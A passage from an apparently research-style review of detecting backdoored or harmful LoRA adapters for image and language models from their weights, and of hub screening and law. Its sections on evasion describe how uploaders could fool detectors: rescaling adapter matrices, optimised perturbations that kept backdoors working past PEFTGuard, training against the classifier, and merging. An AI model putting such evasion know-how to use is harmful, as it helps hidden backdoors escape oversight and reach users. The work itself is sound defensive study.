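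This failure comes from the choice of statistics, since PEFTGuard, which uses the whole update matrix, worked well on ranks it wasn't trained on. Raw weights are the worst choice here because the number of weights grows with the rank.

A classifier's scores can reverse on adapters made by a different method, as PEFTGuard's did on AdaLoRA adapters. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* reports the same reversal in a study of 38 adapters for a small Llama model. Some were trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer in each pair. The experiment reversed the preferences, so that some adapters learned to favour harmful answers and others unhelpful ones. A classifier separated these adapters from harmless ones with an AUROC of 1.00. Its AUROC was 0.00 on a second kind of harmful adapter, made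 without training by calculating a direction from the model's activations and writing it into the adapter's matrices.

Both numbers are less informative than they look. The harmless adapters were trained on single example answers rather than pairs, so the classifier could have reached 1.00 just by recognising DPO. The 0.00 seems to mean that every untrained adapter scored below every DPO adapter, which does not show how the untrained adapters compared with the harmless ones. The untrained adapters also made the model produce incoherent text, so they are a poor stand-in for a working harmful adapter made by another method.

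### Model trees

A model tree is the set of all models fine-tuned from one ancestor, directly or through intermediate versions. Two models with the same architecture belong to different trees if their ancestors started from different weights. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) showed that learning from weights is much easier within a tree than across trees.

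One experiment used two collections of 500 small image classifiers, with each classifier trained on 25 classes chosen at random from the same 50. In one collection, every network started from the same ancestor, which had trained for only one pass through a set of unrelated images. In the other, each started from its own random weights. A linear meta-classifier then predicted which classes each network had learned. Its accuracy was 84.4% for the first collection and 50.2% for the second, where guessing gives 50%, so even a little shared training was enough for it to beat guessing.

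A fine-tuned model's weights are W + ΔW, where W is the base model's weights. Models in the same tree share W, so they differ only in ΔW. Across trees, differences in W are much larger than those in ΔW and hide them. Adapter files leave out W, which removes this problem, but the rows and columns of ΔW in one tree still don't correspond to those in another.

Adding training examples from other trees lowered accuracy. A meta-classifier trained on 350 networks from one tree was 84.4% accurate on that tree. Accuracy fell to 75.2% when 350 networks from a second tree were added, and was 72.4% when three other trees were added. Horwitz and colleagues therefore train a separate classifier, which they call an expert, for each tree.

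Their expert, ProbeX, works on a single layer. For an adapter it computes

y = T Σₗ Mₗ σ(VᵀΔWuₗ)

The vectors uₗ are 128 learned probes. The response to each probe, ΔWuₗ, is what the update would add to the layer's output if the input were uₗ. In the earlier single-direction example, the probe (3, 4) gives (20, 15) and the probe (4, −3) gives (0, 0), so what the classifier can detect depends on the choice of probes. The matrix V shortens each response to 128 numbers, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. A small matrix Mₗ for each probe then transforms the responses before they are added together, and T converts the total into the prediction. This is matrix arithmetic on one layer, so it counts as weight-only reading even though it resembles running the adapter.

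ProbeX can also identify subjects absent from its training adapters. Horwitz and colleagues made 5,000 Stable Diffusion adapters, each trained on pictures from one of 200 categories, mostly animal breeds. They trained ProbeX to convert an adapter's weights into the list of numbers that CLIP, a model that links text and images, assigns to the category's name. For adapters from 30 categories left out of training, the name closest to ProbeX's output, out of those 30, was correct 89.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% for guessing. Without σ, accuracy on these categories fell to 56.4%, although accuracy on familiar categories hardly changed.

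Those adapters all had rank 16 and came from one script, so only the subject was new. They were made for four versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.2 to 1.5, and one expert handled all four. This suggests that a detector for SDXL might also work for adapters made for its many fine-tuned versions, though Horwitz and colleagues did not test an expert on a version left out of its training.

Each new tree needs its own expert. Training one takes under ten minutes on a small graphics processor, but someone must first make and label the adapters it learns from. A few dozen adapters per category may be enough for image subjects, but the agency experiment proposed in the previous section needs 1,000 adapters and up to 67 million model calls. A hub would have to repeat that experiment for every tree it wanted to cover.

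A small number of trees would cover much of a hub. Among about 250,000 Hugging Face models that listed their ancestry in 2024, the 20 largest trees contained half of the models, and the 196 trees with at least 100 models contained over 70%. These figures rely on what uploaders entered in the model cards. Horwitz and colleagues also assigned models to trees from their weights with perfect accuracy, but they tested this on complete image classifiers. An adapter file doesn't contain its ancestor's weights, so a hub would usually have to trust the uploader to name the right base model.

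### From easy tests to hard ones

A held-out test is harder when more of the shortcuts available to a classifier change between training and testing. This gives a rough order of difficulty, although a change in adapter rank that is harmless with one set of features can ruin a classifier that uses another.

| What is new in the test | What the classifier can still rely on | Results from weights |
|---|---|---|
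| The adapter or its seed | Same data sources, recipe and base model | Near-perfect scores for PEFTGuard and for Rane's dataset test; most of Han and colleagues' tests are also here |
| Learning rate or optimiser | Same data sources and base model | Leading directions contained almost no trace of either for Africa and colleagues |
| Rank | Same data sources and training method | PEFTGuard succeeded; Rane's statistics failed |
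| Subject | Same script and kind of picture | 89.8% for Horwitz and colleagues |
| Dataset or type of attack | Same base model and team | Bird AUROC fell from 0.957 to 0.77–0.85 for Africa and colleagues; 42% on domains for Rane; PEFTGuard often missed new triggers |
| Training method | Same base model | PEFTGuard's scores reversed on AdaLoRA |
| Base model from another tree | Little or nothing | A new classifier is necessary |
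| Uploader | Possibly only the base model | No test found |

W2T's retrieval test, which had uneven results, falls between the first and fifth rows because its pool included tasks the network had not been trained on.

### Adapters from a public hub

For the main test, Suriyakumar and colleagues collected about 1,000 ordinary SDXL adapters uploaded to Civitai and trained classifiers to separate those made for adult content from the rest. (They give the total as 1,118, but the two groups add up to 1,018.) The labels came from the uploaders' descriptions, user reports and an automatic check of the example pictures, so some are probably wrong.

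A classifier given compressed raw weights had an AUROC of 0.920, and Gaussian probing, which runs the model, had 0.924. But a classifier given only the size of each layer's update did about as well as the one given raw weights. The makers of adult adapters had used a higher median rank (64 versus 32) and twice the median learning rate, which tends to produce larger updates.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested how much the classifiers depended on the size of the weight updates by rescaling every layer's update to the same size and scoring the adapters again without retraining. The AUROC of the raw-weight classifier fell to 0.832, while that of Gaussian probing rose slightly to 0.943. The fall shows that the raw-weight classifier had been using size as a shortcut, but not how much information remained in the weights, because a classifier trained on rescaled adapters might have scored higher.

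Controlled experiments with randomised training settings would not have revealed this problem. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose ranks and learning rates at random for their controlled collection, and update sizes were similar in both groups. On the hub, update size was a useful clue because different communities had different habits, which could change at any time.

The hub test still used random splits. If one person uploaded 20 adapters in the same style, some would be in the training data and others in the test data, and the classifier could recognise that person's software, settings or picture collection. The same concern applies to the CSAM adapters, all of which Gaussian probing detected, because the paper gives no details of who made them. A stricter test would put all of an uploader's adapters on one side of the split and test only on uploads made after the training data was collected.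 Hubs have the account names and dates this requires.

Even the easier version of this test is missing for language models. Researchers made all the language adapters in the experiments described so far, including the ALFWorld adapters.

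## How easily can an uploader evade a weight-only classifier?

In nearly all the tests so far, nobody was trying to fool the classifier. An uploader who wants to can rewrite the adapter's file without changing how the model behaves, alter the weights of a finished adapter, or train the adapter to evade the classifier. Detection papers include tests of the first two methods but very little on training to evade a classifier, which is probably the most serious threat.

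### Rewriting the file

Only the product BA affects the model, so an uploader can rewrite B and A in infinitely many ways without changing the model's behavior. A detector that depends only on BA gives all these versions the same score. PEFTGuard computes BA before any other step. The leading directions used by Africa and colleagues and the spectral statistics used by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also depend only on this product.

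Some of the other statistics that Lelle tried compare the size of B with the size of A. An uploader can change these without changing the model, because doubling B and halving A multiplies the ratio by four but leaves the product of the two matrices the same. Two of these statistics separated poisoned from clean adapters fairly well on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with AUROCs of 0.867 and 0.875, but a detector should not use such statistics however well they score.

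The configuration file creates a similar problem. It normally records a scaling constant by which the software multiplies BA. An uploader can make BA four times smaller and the constant four times larger without changing how the adapter works, so a detector that measures the size of BA must apply the constant first.

Directions do not have this problem. Africa and colleagues prove that multiplying an update matrix by any nonzero number leaves its leading direction unchanged, except possibly in sign. For example, multiplying an update with strengths 5 and 1 by four gives strengths of 20 and 4 along the same directions. Three of the five statistics that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use (concentration, entropy and kurtosis) also stay the same, while the largest singular value and the norm grow fourfold.

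### Altering a finished adapter

Africa and colleagues altered the weights of their face adapters in several ways and scored the results with an age classifier trained on unaltered adapters:

| Change to the weights | AUROC for age |
|---|---|
| None | 0.992 |
| Random noise, a quarter of the size of the weights | 0.991 |
| Random noise, half the size | 0.989 |
| Random noise, the same size | 0.985 |
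| Random noise, twice the size | 0.971 |
| Multiplying by 0.25 or 4 | 0.992 |
| Rounding to 16 bits | 0.992 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.992 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.990 |
| Equalising the norms | 0.992 |

The results in the rows for multiplying and equalising were almost guaranteed, because the detector uses only directions. Rounding, also called quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits and acts like a small amount of noise.

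A rough calculation explains why noise does so little. Suppose a 1,000 by 1,000 update matrix has a single direction and a typical entry of size 1. Its strength is then 1,000. Random noise of the same size spreads over all directions, and its strongest direction has a strength of only about 63. By the error limit that Africa and colleagues prove, adding this noise turns the leading direction by at most 4 degrees. (Noise added to B and A separately would turn it further.)

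How far a change to the weights can turn the leading direction depends on the gap between the two largest singular values. If they are 5 and 1, a change of strength 0.5 turns it by at most about 8 degrees. If they are 3.7 and 3.5, the same change can make the second direction the leading one. Such small gaps are more likely in adapters trained on varied multi-step tasks, so the results for faces may not apply to them.

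Africa and colleagues' sweep also measures only the detector's score. With noise twice the size of its weights, an adapter may no longer draw a recognisable face, and would then be useless to an uploader.

Sun and colleagues measured both detection and damage in five tests on PEFTGuard, using backdoored film-review adapters for Llama-2-7B. One test added random noise. The other four used FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD and C&W, standard methods for fooling image classifiers, to calculate which changes to the weights would lower a detector's score. FGSM takes a single step, I-FGSM and PGD take several smaller ones, and C&W searches for a change that is both small and effective. Sun and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the detector's training data and settings, uses them to train a copy, optimises against the copy, and then tries the result on the real detector.

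| Change to the weights | Reviews classified correctly | Backdoor works | Missed by PEFTGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Random noise, weak | 97.1% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Random noise, strong | 64.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| FGSM, weak | 90.8% | 84.3% | 14% |
| FGSM, strong | 44.9% | 13.9% | 92% |
| I-FGSM, weak | 97.1% | 98.3% | 16% |
| I-FGSM, medium | 97.1% | 79.1% | 65% |
| I-FGSM, strong | 96.9% | 45.5% | 100% |
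| PGD, weak | 97.1% | 97.5% | 21% |
| PGD, medium | 97.1% | 78.6% | 65% |
| PGD, strong | 83.4% | 40.8% | 100% |
| C&W, least evasive of five settings | 97.1% | 94.0% | 34% |
| C&W, most evasive of five settings | 97.0% | 57.0% | 86.8% |

Random noise never got an adapter past PEFTGuard, even when the noise ruined the adapter. Optimised changes did much better because they are chosen to evade detection. For example, if a detector multiplies 10,000 numbers by learned weights of equal size and adds up the results, random changes to the numbers mostly cancel in the total. Changes of the same size that all push the total in one direction have about 100 times the effect.

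Sun and colleagues conclude that evading PEFTGuard significantly degrades the model, which is true of strong FGSM but only partly true of strong I-FGSM. After strong FGSM, the model classified fewer than half of the reviews correctly. Strong I-FGSM got every adapter past the detector and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The backdoor then worked 45.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 48.1 points. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 49.8 points, so nearly all the individual results must have been close to 0% or 100%. If the figures describe variation between adapters, as they seem to, nearly half of the adapters kept an almost intact backdoor. Sun and colleagues count even occasional toxic replies as a risk, so by that standard a backdoor that works 45% of the time still succeeds for the attacker.

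### Training with the classifier in mind

An uploader controls the whole training process as well as the finished weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker does not use that control to evade their detector. They expect that hiding the signs of a backdoor would make it less effective, but they did not measure this, and they call robustness to adaptive attackers an open problem.

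Africa and colleagues also report two other evasion techniques that were "moderately effective", but withhold the details to avoid helping evaders. They give no scores and do not say whether the techniques alter a finished adapter or change its training. Withholding the details is reasonable given the subject, but the paper's claim of robustness therefore covers only noise, rescaling and reduced precision, and a hub that wanted to use the detector would have to ask the researchers for the details.

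Good results on altered adapters are weak evidence that a classifier will catch adapters trained to evade it. A perturbation test starts from weights that contain the usual signature and measures how far they can change before the classifier stops detecting it. Training can produce very different weights, because many sets of weights produce much the same behaviour. An uploader can therefore search for ordinary-looking weights during training, while the adapter can still adjust to recover any lost capability.

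PEFTGuard withstood noise strong enough to ruin an adapter, but its scores reversed on AdaLoRA adapters, which nobody had designed to evade it. The comparison is imperfect because those backdoors mostly didn't work.

### The adapter must still work

An evader cannot use just any weights, because the adapter still has to work. This is why Africa and colleagues are confident in the output direction. In their simplified model, an uploader can change the trigger word, which affects the input direction, or the strength of the update. But the frozen layers above will draw the subject only if the update adds the right direction to the output.

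The argument applies to a detector only if the sign it uses is necessary for the behaviour, and some signs may not be. Lelle tested which matrices a backdoor depended on. He ran a poisoned adapter on 30 prompts containing the trigger and replaced the outputs of one kind of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with those of a clean adapter. Without any replacement, the backdoor worked on 73.3% of the prompts. Replacing the outputs of the down_proj matrices, which write the feed-forward result, cut this to 3.3% in the most sensitive layers. Replacing those of the attention value matrices never cut it below 46.7%.

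Poisoning enlarged the down_proj matrices by only 1.9%, less than the other two kinds of feed-forward matrix, which grew by 2.6% and 2.9%. The matrices that grew most were therefore not the ones the backdoor depended on most. Lelle compared only one poisoned adapter with one clean one, but the result suggests that an uploader could remove some signs of poisoning without losing much of the behaviour. A defender should prefer signs that can't be removed without breaking the adapter.

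### Does this limit an uploader who wants an agent?

The need to keep an adapter working probably constrains an uploader less when the adapter confers agency. An adapter for one subject has to produce that subject, and a backdoor has to produce its payload, but an agent only has to finish tasks, which different weights can achieve. In Swadha and colleagues' household-game experiment, the attention matrices and the feed-forward matrices could each confer most of the ability without the other.

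Some of the gain may also come from very small changes, such as learning to write commands in the right format. To evade a classifier, an uploader needs only one way of making such a change that the classifier does not recognise.

Long tasks help the defender, however, because small losses add up. If an agent needs 50 correct steps in a row and gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes about 61% of its tasks. At 97% per step, it finishes about 22%. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so the fall would be less steep, but an evasion that makes every step slightly less reliable could still hurt an agent far more than a backdoor that has to produce only one reply.

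No published work appears to have trained agentic adapters to evade a classifier, so it is unknown how much task success an uploader would lose by doing so. The experiment with 1,000 adapters proposed earlier could measure this loss if a separate team with access to the classifier trained some of the adapters to evade it.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in certain simple classifiers that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with all the weights and the training data. Their proof does not extend to adapters for large models.

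These classifiers have one hidden layer, whose weights stay at their random starting values, and the trainer tampers only with the random numbers. For models of any kind, Goldwasser and colleagues prove the weaker result that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model behaves differently from the original. Someone who examines the weights might still notice the added machinery, which the construction is not designed to hide.

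Both proofs require the model to behave normally on all but very rare inputs. An adapter that makes a model a better agent in everyday use cannot be concealed this way, because ordinary tests would reveal the improvement. An adapter that made a model an agent only for the holder of a secret key would be closer to what the proofs describe. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data, like those in PADBench, would not meet their standard of undetectability.

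### Publishing the merged model

An uploader can also merge the adapter into the base model and publish only the full weights, which leaves no adapter file to examine. Lelle lists this as a case where weight inspection may be impossible, because nobody can recover the update.

A hub that has the original base model can still subtract it from the merged model to recover the update, but the uploader may not name the right base model, or may have trained the merged model further. Rounding also adds noise to the recovered update. The leading directions would probably still be detectable, but a detector that relies on a 1% difference in size might fail. Merging is less convenient for the uploader, because a model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and users can no longer swap the adapter in and out.

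### What defenders can do

**Keeping the detector secret** helps only to a degree. The attacker in Sun and colleagues' tests evaded PEFTGuard by optimising the changes only against a copy trained on public data. A hub would therefore have to keep its adapter population secret along with its classifier. The tests do not show how well an attacker would do with a rough copy trained on different adapters. Every accepted or rejected upload also gives the uploader some information, which a hub can limit by not publishing scores and by restricting repeated attempts.

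A weight-only classifier could be retrained on known evasions, as researchers have done for a different problem. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that uses measurements of computer activity to detect hidden AI training. Over five rounds, the researchers designed new ways to evade the current version and then retrained it on them, producing 20 families of evasion strategies. To estimate how the classifier would handle an unforeseen strategy, they trained it on all but one family and tested it on the one left out. They also looked for features that an evader could not suppress without abandoning the training run. The equivalent for adapters would be a sign that disappears only when the adapter stops working, and nobody has yet identified one for agency.

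A defender can combine several signals. Lelle, for example, paired his weight statistic with a test that runs the adapter. The test puts various phrases in front of manipulative prompts and checks whether any of them make the adapter label the prompts benign unusually often. When the phrases included citations of other internet standards from the same series as the trigger, the test flagged all 30 poisoned adapters and none of the four clean ones, even if the trigger itself was not among the phrases.

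When the behavioural test included no related citations, at least one of its two scores missed six of the poisoned adapters, all with fairly weak backdoors. The weight statistic caught all six. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the weight statistic was much less reliable. In a small trial on that model, the behavioural test with related citations included flagged all six poisoned adapters and did not flag the clean one, using the same threshold as before.

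If a hub flags an adapter when either test is positive, an evader must beat both, but harmless adapters are also flagged more often: if each test wrongly flags 1% of them, together they flag up to 2%. Even if the two tests make different mistakes on ordinary adapters, an uploader who designs an adapter with both in mind may still evade them.

A weight statistic can show that an adapter is unusual, and running the flagged adapter can show what it responds to if the tester's prompts come close to the trigger. Lelle's most heavily poisoned adapter gave the wrong label for every prompt with the exact trigger and for 96% of those with similar citations from the same series. It did so for 17% of prompts with citations of other technical authorities and 3% of prompts with random rare phrases. For a suspected agent, the tester would run multi-step tasks, which take far more computation but are needed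 only for the flagged adapters.

A hub that runs only the adapters its classifier flags would not learn that uploaders were evading the classifier, so it should also run a random sample of the rest. If one in 1,000 unflagged adapters had evaded the classifier, a sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them about 63% of the time, but the hub would still need a test that could recognise it.

Goldwasser and colleagues recommend research on removing backdoors without detecting them, because detection can fail. They suggest, for example, adding random noise to a classifier's inputs, which works only if the defender knows roughly how much the backdoor changes those inputs. Sun and colleagues tried three ways of removing a known backdoor from a film-review model using a small set of clean reviews. The best, called fine-mixing, combines the model's weights with those of the original model and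 then trains the result on the clean reviews. It cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7.2%, while accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 96.1%. A user who knows what an adapter is for could do the same, but a hub with thousands of adapters for different purposes would need suitable clean data for each.

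## Could a hub or a regulator screen adapters this way?

A hub screening uploads has to start with the information uploaders provide. Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 image adapters on one platform and found that the level of detail in the files depended mainly on the training program. The program behind 21% of the adapters writes a long record into each file, including the optimiser, the learning rate and facts about the training images. The program behind 45% records only the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. The level of detail varies among the remaining adapters.

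They searched the 13,224 detailed records for signs of a hidden subject. About 12% listed a rare trigger word, but makers of harmless adapters use these too, so that users can call up a character by name. Only 22 adapters combined a rare trigger with extra training pictures meant to keep the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. Hidden subjects could still be common on the platform, because an uploader hiding one could edit or delete the record.

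### What hubs scan for now

Hugging Face scans every file in a model's repository with the antivirus program ClamAV each time someone changes the repository (*Malware Scanning*). It also checks files in the pickle format, which can run code on the computer of anyone who loads them, and displays the software components each file would import so that users can spot suspicious ones (*Pickle Scanning*). The security companies Protect AI and JFrog run further checks for malicious code, and another scan finds passwords and access keys that uploaders left in their files by mistake.

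None of these scans checks what a model can do. Many adapters come in safetensors, a format that stores numbers and labels but no code, so a scanner for malicious code has almost nothing to find in them. Other organisations check for the same things. *Scanning Files*, from the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, describes a model registry that by default uses ClamAV and a second tool that looks for code hidden in model files.

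Hugging Face relies partly on its users to report harmful content. Its *Moderation* page explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion, which may also draw attention to the file. In *Hugging Face*, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that users have reportedly uploaded models that can generate non-consensual sexual images, although the company says it removes models that break its rules. Some of these models are easy to find without reading any weights. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, with file names that state their purpose. A weight-only classifier would add nothing in such cases, because the names already reveal what the models do and the hub has not acted.

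*Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) reports what Civitai told Thorn, a US child-protection organisation, about its practice from November 2024 to January 2025. Thorn did not verify the answers. Civitai said that it used automated tools and human moderators to check each model's title, description and example images for signs of minors. It did not assess whether new uploads could produce abuse material, and attributed this to a lack of automated technology. It had tried running models on a GPU cluster with a fixed set of prompts and checking the images automatically, but did not have enough hardware to do this for every model. It expected to launch a test version later in 2025, so its practice may have changed since. Civitai's current developer documentation lists a ClamAV scan of model files, which checks for malware.

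Once Civitai confirms that a model is harmful, it adds the model's hash, a short code computed from the file, to a list and blocks future uploads that match. An ordinary file hash changes completely if a single number in the file changes, so an uploader can get past the list by rewriting B and A.

Weight-only reading could fix this without a meta-classifier. A hub could store the leading singular directions of each banned adapter, which survive both rewriting and rounding, and compare new uploads with them. The match would have to be very close, because adapters for similar subjects also tend to resemble each other. In the collection of Africa and colleagues, an adapter's nearest neighbour had the same kind of subject 89.6% of the time. Nobody appears to have tested this method on real copies, but it avoids the hardest problems of the others because the hub already knows what the banned adapter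 does.

### False alarms on a hub with a million adapters

Finding adapters that nobody has seen before is harder. Suppose a hub has one million adapters, of which 1% confer agency, and a classifier catches all 10,000 of them. Its usefulness then depends on how many of the other 990,000 it wrongly flags. No such classifier exists, but tests of detectors for other properties give some idea of how far to trust a clean result.

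Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false positives among 50 harmless adapters for each base model. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of getting none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 50 tests, p is 5.8%. A quick approximation is 3/n. Africa and colleagues' age detector made no confident errors on 627 unrelated adapters, so its p is 0.48%. The table applies these rates to the imaginary hub. Precision is the share of flagged adapters that confer agency.

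| Harmless adapters tested without a false alarm | Highest compatible false-positive rate | False flags on the hub | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | about 57,600 | 15% |
| 627 | 0.48% | about 4,700 | 68% |
| 2,670 | 0.11% | about 1,100 | 90% |

These figures are pessimistic, and the actual false-alarm rate could be far lower. But to be fairly sure that nine out of ten flags are right, a hub would need to test about 2,670 harmless adapters without a false alarm. Precision also depends on how common agency-conferring adapters are. If they made up 0.1% of the hub instead of 1%, precision in the second row would fall from 68% to 17%.

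The formula accounts only for chance in the choice of test adapters. It assumes that the hub's adapters resemble the test adapters, which is doubtful in both cases. The 50 harmless adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues came from four datasets, all of which also supplied training adapters for the classifier. The 627 adapters of Africa and colleagues came from one team's training pipeline, and the count of zero applies only to scores above 0.7, a threshold at which the detector might also miss adapters it should catch.

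Classifiers have done worse on real uploads. Gaussian probing, the method of Suriyakumar and colleagues that runs the model, flagged 4.2% of ordinary FLUX adapters from Civitai as likely abuse models. At that rate the imaginary hub would have about 41,600 false flags and a precision of 19%. Errors on a hub also come in groups, because a classifier that misjudges one prolific uploader's training recipe may wrongly flag hundreds of adapters.

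### Running only the flagged adapters

A precision of 15% is too low for removing adapters automatically, but may be good enough for choosing which ones to test. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe their detector as a triage tool, and argue that running every adapter is too slow for a hub. Africa and colleagues suggest using their detector's confidence to decide which adapters to review first.

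In a staged screen, the hub would first read the weights of every upload. At the speed that Han and colleagues measured, decomposing an adapter with 252 matrices takes about 0.2 seconds, so a million adapters would take one machine about 55 hours, plus the time to load the files. The hub would then run the flagged adapters in a sandbox, an isolated environment where their tool calls can't affect anything outside. Running one adapter through the household game ALFWorld takes up to 6,700 model calls:

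| Adapters run in the sandbox | Model calls |
|---|---|
| All one million | up to 6.7 billion |
| Flagged, at a 5.8% false-positive rate | up to 453 million |
| Flagged, at a 0.48% false-positive rate | up to 99 million |

Even the worse classifier would save 93% of the calls. But the hub would miss more agency-conferring adapters, because both the classifier and the sandbox test have to catch each one. If the classifier catches 80% of them and the sandbox test detects 90% of those, the hub finds 72% and misses 2,800 of the 10,000.

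The sandbox test also has to include the right tasks. An adapter that makes a model good at database work may do nothing in a household game, and testing several families of tasks would multiply the compute required. More seriously, the sandbox test will usually miss a hidden trigger, so a hub that treats a normal result as clearance would release the adapters that weight-only reading is meant to find. A hub should therefore keep a strong backdoor flag on record even if the sandbox test finds nothing.

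### Who would make the reference adapters?

The first stage needs a labelled population of adapters for each base model. Creating one for agency with the experiment proposed earlier would take up to 67 million model calls. That many calls would be enough to run 10,000 uploaded adapters through ALFWorld, or 2,000 through five such sets of tasks. For a base model with fewer uploads than that, skipping the classifier and running every adapter would take less compute.

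Hugging Face has many base models of that kind. Making a population for each of the 196 larger model trees that Horwitz and colleagues counted would take up to 13 billion calls, about twice as many as it would take to run a million adapters through ALFWorld. Covering only the 20 largest would take up to 1.3 billion. Adapters on image hubs are concentrated on fewer base models. FLUX, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 accounted for 91% of the adapters in Africa and colleagues' survey, although FLUX has several variants.

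The developer of a base model is the most natural choice to make the population of adapters, because it has the computing power and could make them once, before release, for every hub that hosts the model. But it has little reason to pay for this, and developers of open models often have no continuing relationship with the people who adapt them. Hubs have the uploads and would benefit directly, but Civitai reported that it lacked the hardware even to run its models through a set of prompts.

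A public body could train the adapters and classifiers instead. Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained about 4,730 adapters for their study on Isambard, a British supercomputer. A public body could also share the classifiers with hubs but keep the adapters private, so that uploaders could not use them to train a copy of a classifier and practise evading it.

### The law on uploaders and hubs

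The European Union's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to, among other things, document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, the indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for most models is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

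An adapter comes nowhere near this. Training one for a model with seven billion weights on 10 million tokens takes roughly

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷

operations, which is about 80,000 times too few. The author of an adapter is therefore almost never a provider of a general-purpose model, however much the adapter improves the base model. An author who sells a complete product built on an adapter may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system, depending mostly on what the product is for. A hub does not become the provider of a model just because someone else uploads it there.

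Hubs come under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. Article 8 bars authorities from imposing a general obligation on online services to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegal activity. An EU regulator therefore could not use this law to make Hugging Face scan every adapter for anything illegal. The hub may choose to scan, and under Article 7 it does not lose its protection from liability merely by doing so in good faith. It can lose that protection if it learns of illegal content and fails to act quickly. It is unclear whether an unreviewed flag counts as such knowledge, and the answer may depend on the classifier's precision. A hub without the staff to review flags therefore has a reason not to run a scanner.

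A hub that removes an adapter must also give the uploader its reasons, and larger hubs must offer a way to complain and must publish indicators of how accurate their automated tools are. Civitai added an appeal form in October 2026 for uploaders whose models it had removed, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026).

British law goes further on abuse material. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed for creating it. The definition includes electronic information adapted for that purpose, so it appears to cover an adapter even though an adapter cannot produce images without its base model. A weight-only scan generates no images, but the hub still holds the file, and a moderator who runs the adapter to confirm a flag could commit an offence. The government's scheme for authorised testers is meant for AI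 developers and child-protection organisations that ministers designate, so it does not help a hub that has not been designated.

American companies have a similar problem. In Thorn's *Safety by Design Annual Progress Report* (2025), Meta says that the federal ban on attempting to create abuse material limits its safety testing. Portnoff's presentation *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2025) lists legal ambiguity about such testing as an obstacle to assessing models, along with the lack of scalable methods and the reliance on prompting. Reading only the weights would avoid all three obstacles, so screening for abuse material is the strongest case for it.

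None of these laws appears to restrict an adapter merely because it makes a model a better agent.

### What should follow from a flag

An adapter made to produce abuse material has no legitimate use, so a hub that suspects one can withhold it while someone checks. The hub should pass the file to an organisation authorised to examine it, and should not publish the suspicion, since the accusation is serious and many flags will be wrong. At a precision of 15%, 85% of the people flagged would be innocent. Blocking their uploads for a few days would do them limited harm, but automatically reporting them to the police could do a great deal.

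Most adapters that confer agency are lawful and useful. People make them so that a model can book travel or manage files, and a hub that blocked them would remove products its users want. A detector for agency would not show which of them are dangerous. If 100 of the 10,000 agency-conferring adapters on the imaginary hub were made for something harmful, such as breaking into computers, only 1% of the adapters flagged by even a perfect agency detector would be dangerous.

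If the classifier flags an adapter for agency, the most reasonable response is probably to add a label warning users to limit the tools they connect until they have tested it. But if most labels are wrong, users will learn to ignore them. The hub could also ask uploaders whether an adapter is meant for tool use. This would take less work and probably be more accurate, since most uploaders have no reason to lie. The classifier could then look for adapters whose weights contradict the uploader's answer, a much smaller group.

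Hubs could also require uploaders to state each adapter's base model and rank, which the standard format leaves optional. This would take honest uploaders almost no effort and would let the hub choose the right classifier.

### The case for and against

Supporters of weight-only screening mostly present it as one check among several. Africa and colleagues propose using it alongside metadata review and matching against known abuse images, and they invite law enforcement and moderation teams to test it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues go further and claim their method is suitable for vetting whole repositories. Their perfect scores do not support that claim, because the tests used one team's adapters and included no attempt at evasion.

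Others doubt that the weights alone can settle whether an adapter is harmful. Han and colleagues call for caution, and Suriyakumar and colleagues stress the importance of context. Some hubs already take context into account. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* says that the company, which hosts software projects, judges possible violations in context, including how a project is configured and marketed. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* recommends considering where a model comes from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. A weight-only classifier can help establish where a model comes from, but it can't show how developers handle it or how people have used it.

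This objection is much stronger for agent adapters than for adapters that generate abuse material. No context makes it acceptable to publish an adapter for generating images of child abuse, so a hub mainly needs to know what the adapter was made for. But the same adapter for finding security flaws could help a company test its own network or a criminal attack someone else's.

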